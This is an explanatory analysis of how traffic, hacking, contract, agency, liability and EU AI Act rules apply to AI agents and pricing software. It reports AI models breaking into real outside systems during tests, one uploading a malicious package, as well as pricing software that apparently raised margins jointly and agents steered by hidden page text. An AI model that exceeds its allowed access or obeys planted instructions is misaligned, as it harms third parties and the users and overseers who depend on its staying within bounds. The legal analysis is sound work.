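Software can also assist human operators. Compare the Cloud describes an analysis of 139 ships whose crews used warning software from Orca AI. Severe close encounters were 52% less frequent in months 10 to 12 than in the first three months. Orca AI and an insurer carried out the analysis without a control group, so other causes, such as season or route, could explain some of the drop.

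### Two gas stations

The clearest evidence that the mix of humans and machines matters comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measures the software's effect on the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and what the stations pay for fuel.

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. A station might also have bought the software because its margins were already changing, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, since a head office decides for many stations at once.

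Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. If the gains had come only from software that was better at judging what customers would pay, those stations should have gained as well. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to the 2020 working paper by Assad and the same coauthors. Harrington (2024) quotes the later finding that in markets with three stations, margins also rose only if every station used the software.

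Suppose 100 towns have two stations each, and half of the 200 stations use pricing software. If every town has one station with software and one without, the 2020 figures imply no change in margins. If both stations use software in 50 towns and neither does in the other 50, the figures imply that margins rise by 28% in the first group, or 14% on average across all 100 towns if the towns are otherwise alike. A regulator who tracked only the share of stations with software would see no difference between the two cases.

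The headquarters method is reliable only if head offices that bought software did not also change something else that affected margins. Germany also requires stations to report price changes as they happen, which gave the researchers their data and might make it easier for software to watch a rival. The study doesn't show how the margins rose. The programs may have learned that cutting prices brings retaliation, or the stations may have bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the second possibility, in which the supplier is the hub and the stations are the spokes.

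Timing can matter as much as location. In the Flash Crash, the fast traders behaved as they did on other days, but few ordinary buyers were left to trade with. On the road, the mix of humans and machines changes with every car a robotaxi meets, so a citywide average rate doesn't show what happens when, for example, two robotaxis meet in a narrow street.

### Three ways to manage a mix

Lawmakers can apply one rule to everybody, make priority depend on equipment, or keep people and machines apart. Most of the evidence concerns the first option, because most places use it. Robotaxis drive under the ordinary traffic code, and Waymo's record shows that a machine can do this with far fewer injuries than human drivers in the same areas, though the school bus incidents show that it can still make mistakes under that code. German competition law applied to gas station managers and pricing software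 alike, yet margins rose in towns where both stations used software. A common rule seems to work best when it names the conduct it is meant to prevent. A rule that relies on people's habits, such as the difficulty two managers have in keeping prices up without talking, can stop working without anybody breaking it.

There are almost no measurements of conditional priority. The FAA's proposal to give drones priority over many aircraft without transmitters has not taken effect, so there are no encounters to study. The nearest case is the Norwegian strait, where a local rule told pleasure boats to keep away, as far as possible, from commercial vessels, while the collision regulations based priority only on which side the other boat was on. The ferry's captain and the pleasure boaters sometimes disagreed about who had priority, and the legal position was unclear. The local rule depended on the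 type of vessel, which a skipper can usually see. A transmitter is harder to see, so priority based on one might confuse people more, unless both sides have a display showing who must yield.

Ship traffic provides some evidence for separation. *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, a study of Puget Sound near Seattle, found no close encounters between ships. Cargo ships kept to marked traffic lanes, and ferries, which have to cross those lanes, took longer routes to stay clear of the cargo ships. Some of the safety therefore depended on ferries using extra time and fuel. All the ships had crews, however, so the study supports lanes in general but provides little evidence about machines.

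Robotaxis have also been partly separated from other traffic. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout the institute's study period, and both comparisons exclude freeways, so neither shows how the cars perform at high speed among trucks. Separation by time has hardly been tried on the road. In late 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, but the company kept driving. A one-term trial would have shown the city how many violations such a ban prevents and how many rides Waymo would lose.

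### Why these numbers cannot rank the laws

None of these studies compares one legal approach with another. Arizona regulates robotaxis more lightly than California, but the crash figures don't show which state's approach is safer. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate in Phoenix and 76% below it in San Francisco, which would slightly favor Arizona. In Waymo's own later figures, the reductions were 71% and 90%, which would favor California. Waymo ran similar cars in both cities. Which city had the larger reduction changed with the benchmark and the years, and the law may have had no effect on it.

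Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was also lower than California's over the study period ($300 versus $1,000), so police records show more minor crashes by human drivers in Phoenix than they would under California's threshold.

Companies also choose where to operate. A cautious firm may start in a city with wide, dry streets, and a state with strict permits may attract only firms that would have been careful anyway. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and the company stopped its driverless service, so the state's later figures cover the companies that remained. A good record in California could mean that strict permits make companies safer, that they remove unsafe companies, or that Waymo would have done equally well without strict permits.

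A fairer test would follow one company's cars in two neighboring places, before and after one of those places changed its law. Researchers would need every company's crashes and miles by month and place, and the dates when the company being studied updated its software. NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies nationwide to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend such a requirement, with separate figures for trips with and without a human supervisor.

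## How far do existing laws already reach AI agents?

Baker McKenzie found few American laws or court decisions that mention AI agents, but rules written for people usually cover an agent that does the same things online. Suppose a traveler asks the AI agent in her web browser to buy a ticket to Denver for no more than $400. The agent signs in to the airline's site with her saved password, accepts the site's terms and pays $700. While looking for a cheaper seat, it opens a stranger's booking and copies his passport number into the summary it writes for her. Existing law applies to every step, but it is possible that nobody is legally responsible for some of them.

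### Signing in

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. A traveler is allowed to use her own airline account, but the airline might not want her AI agent using it. Amazon took this kind of dispute to court in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity over its browser, Comet.

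Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, its AI agent, the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to proceed. Before Comet launched, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Browsers identify themselves to each site with a short line of text. Identifying the agent in that line would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. In March 2026 a district judge who thought it was a close case ordered Perplexity to stay out of the store.

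On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the three-judge panel that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and that the Assistant is a tool. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, so the user accesses them, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so the judges resolved doubts in the defendant's favor. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

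The appeals judges refused to treat software as a person, which left the user as the one who acted. NHTSA had done the opposite in 2016, when it treated Google's software as the driver. Both were interpreting a word written for humans, and both limited their answers to the facts before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The panel left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself gain access.

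The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that companies operating agents should avoid connecting their own computers directly to other people's sites. The answer might therefore change if the traveler's agent ran on its developer's servers and signed in from there, although she would notice no difference. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a software trade group's complaint that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it.

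Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on August 18 (Yona, 2026), arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant.

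### Accepting the terms

The E-SIGN Act protects a contract that an electronic agent helped form only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so courts must decide. Most states have a companion statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms.

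Customers rarely read such terms themselves, so the law would be doing nothing new by holding the traveler to text she never saw. A clause that bans AI agents is more awkward, because an agent that clicks "I agree" may bind her to the ban and break it at the same time.

Amazon's ban works this way. Muse users see a message that refers to the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". The customer made that promise, while Meta, which built the agent, may never have agreed to anything. Amazon told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps and online travel agencies do. That position is reasonable for a small restaurant but less so for Amazon, which launched its own shopping agents in 2025 and can use its terms to keep out competitors.

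Rules on what sellers must disclose depend more heavily on a human reader. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes people evaluate product information, and that this assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase. An agent could read a whole notice, which few people do, but a warning in bold type is meant to make a person hesitate and may not have that effect on software.

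### Paying too much

Under the law of agency, someone who acts for another person, the principal, has actual authority when the principal has granted it, and apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it exists. The traveler's agent had no actual authority to spend $700. But the airline saw her account, password and card, so it had good reason to think the purchase was hers, and she is probably bound by it.

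The United Nations has a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to adopt. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), it makes the user responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way. For example, an airline should question an order for 700 seats, but it would have no reason to question a $700 fare.

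A human travel agent who ignored a spending limit would owe the traveler the difference. Software has no money, so the part of agency law that makes agents compensate their principals doesn't work for AI agents. Agency law also has no role for the developer, the obvious substitute. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting and hidden influence over an agent that supposedly works for its user. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them.

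Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, lets consumers dispute errors. Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, warns that consumers would not have this protection when an agent orders the wrong item or pays an obviously mistaken price. He is probably right. If the bank treats the agent as the customer's tool, the payment is the customer's own. If it treats the agent as another person, the payment still generally counts as authorized, because the customer supplied the password and had not told the bank that the agent's access had ended.

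But Clemens overstates the loss of rights. Regulation E mainly covers theft and payments that go through incorrectly, so it would not refund a person who clicked on the $700 fare herself. An agent does create a new way for her to end up paying a price she had expressly refused. Clemens wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, to state that people who authorize an agent keep their right to dispute errors. That would be a small amendment, though the bureau would have to decide whether banks should pay for mistakes they could not have seen.

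The reason for the overpayment affects who bears the loss:

| Why the agent paid $700 | Who probably bears the loss today |
|---|---|
| It misunderstood the $400 limit | The traveler, unless she can prove that the developer was careless |
| Hidden text on a web page steered it to a more expensive fare | Whoever planted the text, if anyone can find them, and otherwise the traveler |
| The developer set it to favor airlines that pay commission | The developer, if it misled her about this |
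| A thief used her debit card details | Mostly the bank, under Regulation E |

The traveler can't easily tell the first three apart, because she sees only a receipt. Her best remedy may be a rule that has nothing to do with software. American airlines that sell tickets directly must either hold a fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. The rule helps her because it applies no matter who made the mistake or why.

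### Exposing a stranger's data

Suppose a flaw in the airline's site shows a booking to anyone who enters its number, and the agent found the stranger's passport details by trying numbers close to the traveler's own. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the traveler is the one who accessed the booking. But she did not know about it, and the CFAA requires intent. The developer's employees did not intend the access either, so possibly nobody has committed an offense. Ritchie and colleagues feared the same loophole in British hacking law.

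A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The stranger could sue the airline for its insecure site or the developer for an agent that guesses booking numbers. He could in theory sue the traveler too, though she did little that was careless. He would have to show that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would and that this failure caused him real harm. Real harm can be difficult to show, since American federal courts generally do not award damages for a mere risk that someone will misuse exposed data.

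One test of carelessness, named after the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a screen asking users to confirm each purchase costs $1 per booking in time and lost customers, and each overpayment costs $300. Under this test, leaving out the screen is negligent if the agent overpays once in 200 bookings, an expected harm of $1.50 per booking, but not if it overpays once in 1,000, an expected harm of 30 cents. The developer may know the error rate, but the traveler and the stranger can't find it out without a lawsuit.

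### Ruling out the excuse that the software did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misled a passenger through its chatbot. He had asked about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family, and the chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

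The decision doesn't bind courts, and the chatbot was not an AI agent. But the tribunal held that a company must take care over what its software tells customers, just as it must over the rest of its website, and that reasoning applies easily to an agent. It helps the traveler less, because she was using her own software, not the airline's.

California went further with AB 316, in force since January 2026. Anyone sued for harm allegedly caused by AI that they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes one defense but does not create a new liability. Baker McKenzie explains that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is often much the same as arguing that the agent acted by itself, but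 in a form that courts know how to assess.

Since 1985, EU product liability rules have made producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. A revised directive explicitly counts software as a product. Member countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they assess whether it is defective. The Learned Hand problem largely disappears because the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

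The directive now covers software, but its list of harms is still better suited to physical products, which limits how far it reaches AI agents. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy does not count by itself. A developer could therefore be liable if its agent deleted the traveler's family photographs, but not for the $300 overpayment or the exposure of the stranger's passport number.

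### The case for adjusting what exists

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues against what he calls technological exceptionalism, the belief that a new technology is so disruptive that it needs its own legal framework. He points out that calls for a new regime recur with each new technology, while the old frameworks have adapted to major changes over decades or centuries. He thinks today's agents resemble ordinary products more closely than people assume. Like Easterbrook, he trusts general law, but he proposes more specific changes to it.

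His argument starts from incentives. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should answer for harm when they understand the risk, as when a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Making developers pay for all harm could stop them from releasing useful but imperfect tools, so a user's responsibility should grow with her ability to make an informed choice. On this view, the developer should bear most of the traveler's loss unless it had clearly warned her that the agent sometimes ignores spending limits.

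Herbosch would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, but he admits that American law does not yet work this way. Courts hold manufacturers strictly liable when an individual item is made with a flaw, but they usually judge a flawed design by whether a reasonably safer one was available. Bad training data normally counts as a design problem. The analogy to a manufacturing defect is strained because such a defect makes one item worse than the others, while bad training data affects every copy of a model. The argument from incentives is a better case for the change.

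He borrows from medical malpractice law to handle uncertain causes. When a doctor's mistake may have changed the outcome, some courts award damages in proportion to the probability that it did. If identity theft costs the stranger $1,000, and there is a 40% chance that a careful design would have prevented it, the stranger would receive $400. He would get nothing under the ordinary rule that a cause must be more likely than not.

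Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for ways to prevent them through software engineering, where others would rely on the law. They don't think courts should apply agency law to software directly, since a program doesn't respond to penalties. Much online commerce works through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one company's server accepts from other programs. If an airline's booking API has no request for viewing a stranger's booking, an agent cannot view it by that route, whatever its instructions are. Developers can also train agents to respect a duty of loyalty, which Desai and Riedl find missing from current practice, and have them explain their plan to the user before they act.

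A technical limit can stop a mistake before it causes a loss, which no lawsuit can do, but only where someone has built one. Comet's Assistant uses the pages that Amazon made for people, so it can try anything a customer could click on. Site owners also set limits to suit themselves. When Amazon blocked Muse, it showed that a server's owner can control an agent without winning a lawsuit, even to block a product its customers want.

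### When knowledge and control sit elsewhere

Reed and colleagues are more doubtful about extending existing regulation. Regulators hold a company responsible on the assumption that it can foresee and control the risks of its activity. Reed and colleagues examined British online platform, data protection and financial rules, as well as the EU's AI Act, and argue that other companies now have much of the necessary knowledge and control.

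Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay customers' bills. One company trains the underlying model and knows that it sometimes mistakes text in a document for an instruction, but doesn't know the model is used to pay bills. Another company adapts the model and connects it to a payment system. The bank knows its customers but may not know about the model's weakness. The customers had no part in these choices. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks appear only when the components work together. Knight Capital, by contrast, ran its own trading code and could have tested it.

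The bank could treat the agent like an employee, whose conduct it is already responsible for. Reed and colleagues think the comparison is weak because agents are less predictable than staff, may mistake correlation for cause and can't reliably explain themselves. When a language model describes its reasoning, they write, the explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth". This weakens Desai and Riedl's hope that explanations will help users correct an agent's mistakes afterwards. It affects their idea of showing the user a plan in advance less, because the user can refuse the plan and software can check the agent's actions against it.

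The Mills Review, which Britain's FCA published in 2026, also warned that a regulator might not be able to identify who is responsible for the outcome of an AI system's decision. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

A large bank can solve part of the problem with a contract that makes its supplier disclose known faults and pay for losses. A small firm that buys a standard agent on standard terms lacks the bargaining power to get such a contract. Reed and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about small firms, which regulators would hold to duties they cannot perform. They and Herbosch agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want developers to carry more of the burden. Herbosch would have courts impose it after an accident, while Reed and colleagues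 want regulators to reach the developer beforehand.

### Would it be illegal if a person did it?

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. Some legal scholars would apply this rule to AI agents, which would avoid much of the argument about what the company using the agent could foresee. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and software has no legal duties to break.

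One way around this is what the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls the fictive approach, under which an AI agent breaks the law if a human would have broken it by taking the same action. This requires no new legal status for software and matches how people already talk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act defines traffic infractions by self-driving cars in much the same way. The approach works for running a red light because the offense consists only of passing the light.

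The Institute for Law & AI prefers to impose actual legal duties on AI agents, without giving them rights. Its strongest reason is that agents will do things no human could. Suppose the traveler's agent makes 5,000 copies of itself and each copy tries two booking numbers. A person who tried two wrong numbers would have done nothing unlawful, while 5,000 people who coordinated the same attempts might be conspirators. One person who tried 10,000 numbers would look like a hacker. Each comparison is reasonable, and a judge would have no principled way to choose among them.

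The institute's other reasons for giving AI agents real legal duties are mixed. A law written only for AI agents, such as a duty to identify themselves to websites, does not fit the fictive approach, because no human could break it. But a legislature can put such a duty on the developer, as California did when it required robotaxi companies to clear their cars from emergency areas. The institute also thinks that real duties would give courts a basis for employer liability, though it concedes that courts could use the fiction there too. Imposing duties would also make it easier to give AI agents rights later, but that is an advantage only to people who want to keep that option open.

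Real duties would not enable the agent to pay the stranger either, so lawmakers would still need to choose which person or company must pay. The main practical gain would be a clearer standard for developers to build into their agents and for courts to apply when deciding whether an agent did wrong.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, several AI companies accidentally created test cases for these laws. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted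 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In these tests the developer was also the user, so the problem of divided knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe hardly arises. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would not protect the developer either, because there was no separate customer who could be said to have gained access. Hacking law still fits badly, because the engineers meant to attack only a practice target. A June 2026 executive order directed federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That description does not fit an engineer whose network setting was faulty.

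The fictive approach gives a partial answer. A human tester whose employer had said the target was a simulation would probably lack the intent required for a hacking offence, but a tester who ignored signs that the target was real would be harder to excuse. To apply that distinction to Claude, a court would have to decide what the model had noticed and believed, using records that the developer holds.

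Negligence fits much better. Mistakenly connecting a system trained to break into computers to the open internet is a familiar kind of carelessness, and after the first reported case no developer could call the risk unforeseeable. AB 316 would stop a developer sued in California from arguing that its model had acted autonomously. But victims can sue only if they know that something happened. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. Data breach laws generally require the organization that held the data to report a breach, not the one whose software broke in.

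The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, under a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress added to its powers in 1938. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an inquiry begun that summer. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

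For these events, deception would be easier for the FTC to prove than unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important to them, so the FTC could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers knew. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that consumers suffered substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. That is harder here because most of the known victims of the break-ins were organizations that had never bought anything from the developers.

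The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban. It usually obtains an order telling the company what to do, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC could use such an order to impose testing and reporting duties on a developer, even though the law never mentions AI. But the order would bind only that developer, and its competitors would have to guess whether the FTC expected the same of them.

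## How have rules written specially for AI dealt with agents?

The European Union's AI Act was written specifically for AI, but AI agents have already made parts of it look outdated. When the European Commission proposed it, a typical AI system did one job, such as ranking job applicants or recognizing faces. The Act's most demanding requirements will first apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and many of the systems they cover will do different jobs on request.

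### A regime that needed its own supplement

Most of the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and some kinds of social scoring. It classes other systems as high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or because people use them in one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement. A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, design it so that people can oversee it and enter it in an EU database. Suppliers of chatbots and similar systems only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no duties on the rest, which the European Commission estimated at 85% of AI systems when it proposed the Act.

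Sorting by use doesn't work for a model with many uses, so lawmakers added separate rules for "general-purpose" models late in the negotiations. Developers of the most capable ones must test for and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of human control and help with cyberattacks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

An AI agent can fall under both sets of rules, with different dates and different enforcers. Suppose one company builds an agent on another company's model:

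| The agent | Rules that apply | Main enforcer | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a plane ticket for its user | Disclosure at most | National authority | August 2, 2026 |
| Screens job applicants | High-risk, sensitive area | National authority | December 2, 2027 |
| Is a safety component of a medical device | High-risk, regulated product | National authority | August 2, 2028 |
| Runs on one of the most capable models | Duties on the model's developer | The Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2026 |

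In June 2026, the EU delayed the two dates for its high-risk AI rules by 16 and 12 months, partly because the technical standards that spell out the requirements were not ready.

There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents, so they are not a separate category. But the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said more confidently that the Act needs no update for agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

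The Commission is therefore extending its own regime by reinterpreting it, and it is right that the Act's definitions cover agents. Under the Act, an AI system can have "varying levels of autonomy" and can make decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments". The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the list of sensitive areas without a new law, but no entry on that list would fit an agent, because an agent is not a use.

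### Where the duties miss

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act covers agents but fits them poorly. It classifies a system by its intended use, and a general agent has no single intended use. Under draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026, a supplier can keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class only by consistently ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

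Under the June 2026 amendments, a customer who puts a system to a high-risk use that its supplier did not intend takes on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system in that way. A small recruitment agency that tells a general-purpose agent to shortlist candidates could therefore take on the supplier's duties without any help from the supplier.

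The Act also places most duties on the supplier, before the sale, although what an agent can do depends heavily on the accounts, tools and permissions its user grants later. Organizations that use high-risk systems must monitor them, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee them. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, they are not clearly required to set up the oversight measures the supplier recommends. MiFID II, by contrast, makes the firm that runs a trading algorithm responsible for the testing, the limits and the kill function. The Act leaves the obligations of companies that make tools for agents, such as payment connectors, mostly to private contracts.

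High-risk systems must have a stop button or something similar. But a person can press it only after noticing a problem, and by then an agent may have sent a payment or deleted a file and have no safe state to return to. Suppliers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, which is hard when the model, a tool and the customer's settings all contributed. The authorities receive most of their other information before launch, so it can become misleading within a few months.

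These criticisms apply less to the rules for general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance with those rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for assessing risk throughout a model's life and testing the model as part of an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its 24 signatories, while Meta has refused to sign. The Code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, but each developer decides which ones are suitable. It is stricter about responsibility inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four separate roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An official investigating an incident can therefore ask who was supposed to prevent it.

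Suppliers of high-risk systems also usually classify their own systems and check their own compliance, and they need no official approval before a sale. By contrast, Japan's crewless cargo ships had to pass government inspections first. Even suppliers acting in good faith can find classification hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not firmly classify almost 40%. The EU AI Act was not yet final then, so the share may be lower now.

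Enforcement is split between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent if one company makes both, as is the case for the best-known agents. If a startup builds its agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. If such an agent misbehaves in five countries, five national authorities and the AI Office could be involved, each with part of the evidence.

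The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, and Agence Europe later reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. METR, a private organization that mainly tests what agents can do, has 30 people working on that alone. The AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000. Agencies that apply older rules are short of staff too, as the FAA found when it had to review drone waivers one by one, but a new regulator has to hire before it has built a reputation.

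### An escape from the laboratory

The Act's first big test involves agents that were not on sale. When agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

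The companies may have a good defense. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the break-ins.

One reply is that the article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, and an attack on a real company's servers sounds like that. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose, to gather data on a system in its intended role. An accidental escape fits neither the article's exemption nor its exception for real-world testing very well.

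The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, develops the argument most fully in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He argues that a company has deployed a model once it makes it available to its own staff, unless it built and uses the model solely for scientific research, and that testing is exempt only before that release to staff. Whether the Act covers an incident could then depend on whether employees were already using the model for ordinary work when the test went wrong, even though the harm to the company it broke into would be the same.

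The last route relies on the duty to assess risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of the most capable models must consider risks from development as well as from use, so this is probably the Commission's strongest ground, at least for a model that later goes on sale.

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a developer that refuses, but these powers do little about a model that its developer has never released. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, understated the powers when he told MLex that the AI Office can do no more than issue fines and cannot keep a model off the European market.

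The drafters set the boundary at the point where a product reaches the market because they borrowed from product safety law, which covers goods such as toasters that can't harm the public until they are sold. An agent with an internet connection can do damage from inside the laboratory, before it reaches that boundary. People usually argue for fixing a boundary in advance because it provides certainty, but the companies, the Commission and one of the law's own negotiators disagree about what this one means.

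California later drew a different boundary. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models. This fits the break-ins better, although Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules based on a developer's size can miss dangerous agents from smaller companies. California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. Neither allegation depends on whether a model had reached the market. A boundary based on what an agent can reach, such as computers its developer doesn't own, would probably have lasted longer than one based on when the developer starts selling it.

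### Lighter instruments

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary and carries no penalties. It advises organizations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to choose suitable tasks, limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and decide when a person must approve an action. It also advises them to test and monitor the agent and tell its users what it can do. The framework covers the group on which the EU places the lightest duties, and Singapore can revise it without passing a law. But it gives third parties no right to sue if an agent exposes their data, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

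The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting adds little to contract law. The UN Commission on International Trade Law wrote it in 2024 for legislatures, and it has no effect until a country enacts it. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an automated system formed it. A user escapes responsibility for her agent's mistake only if she could not reasonably have expected it and the other party should have spotted it. Under these rules, the traveler would probably have to pay for her agent's $700 ticket. The parties can agree on different rules, and the Model Law requires nothing of the company that built the agent.

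American standards work is more technical. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organizations can identify software agents and control what they may do, starting from the standards organizations already use for logins and permissions. NIST's guidance is generally not binding outside the federal government, though buyers often write it into contracts. Companies are also building protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so.

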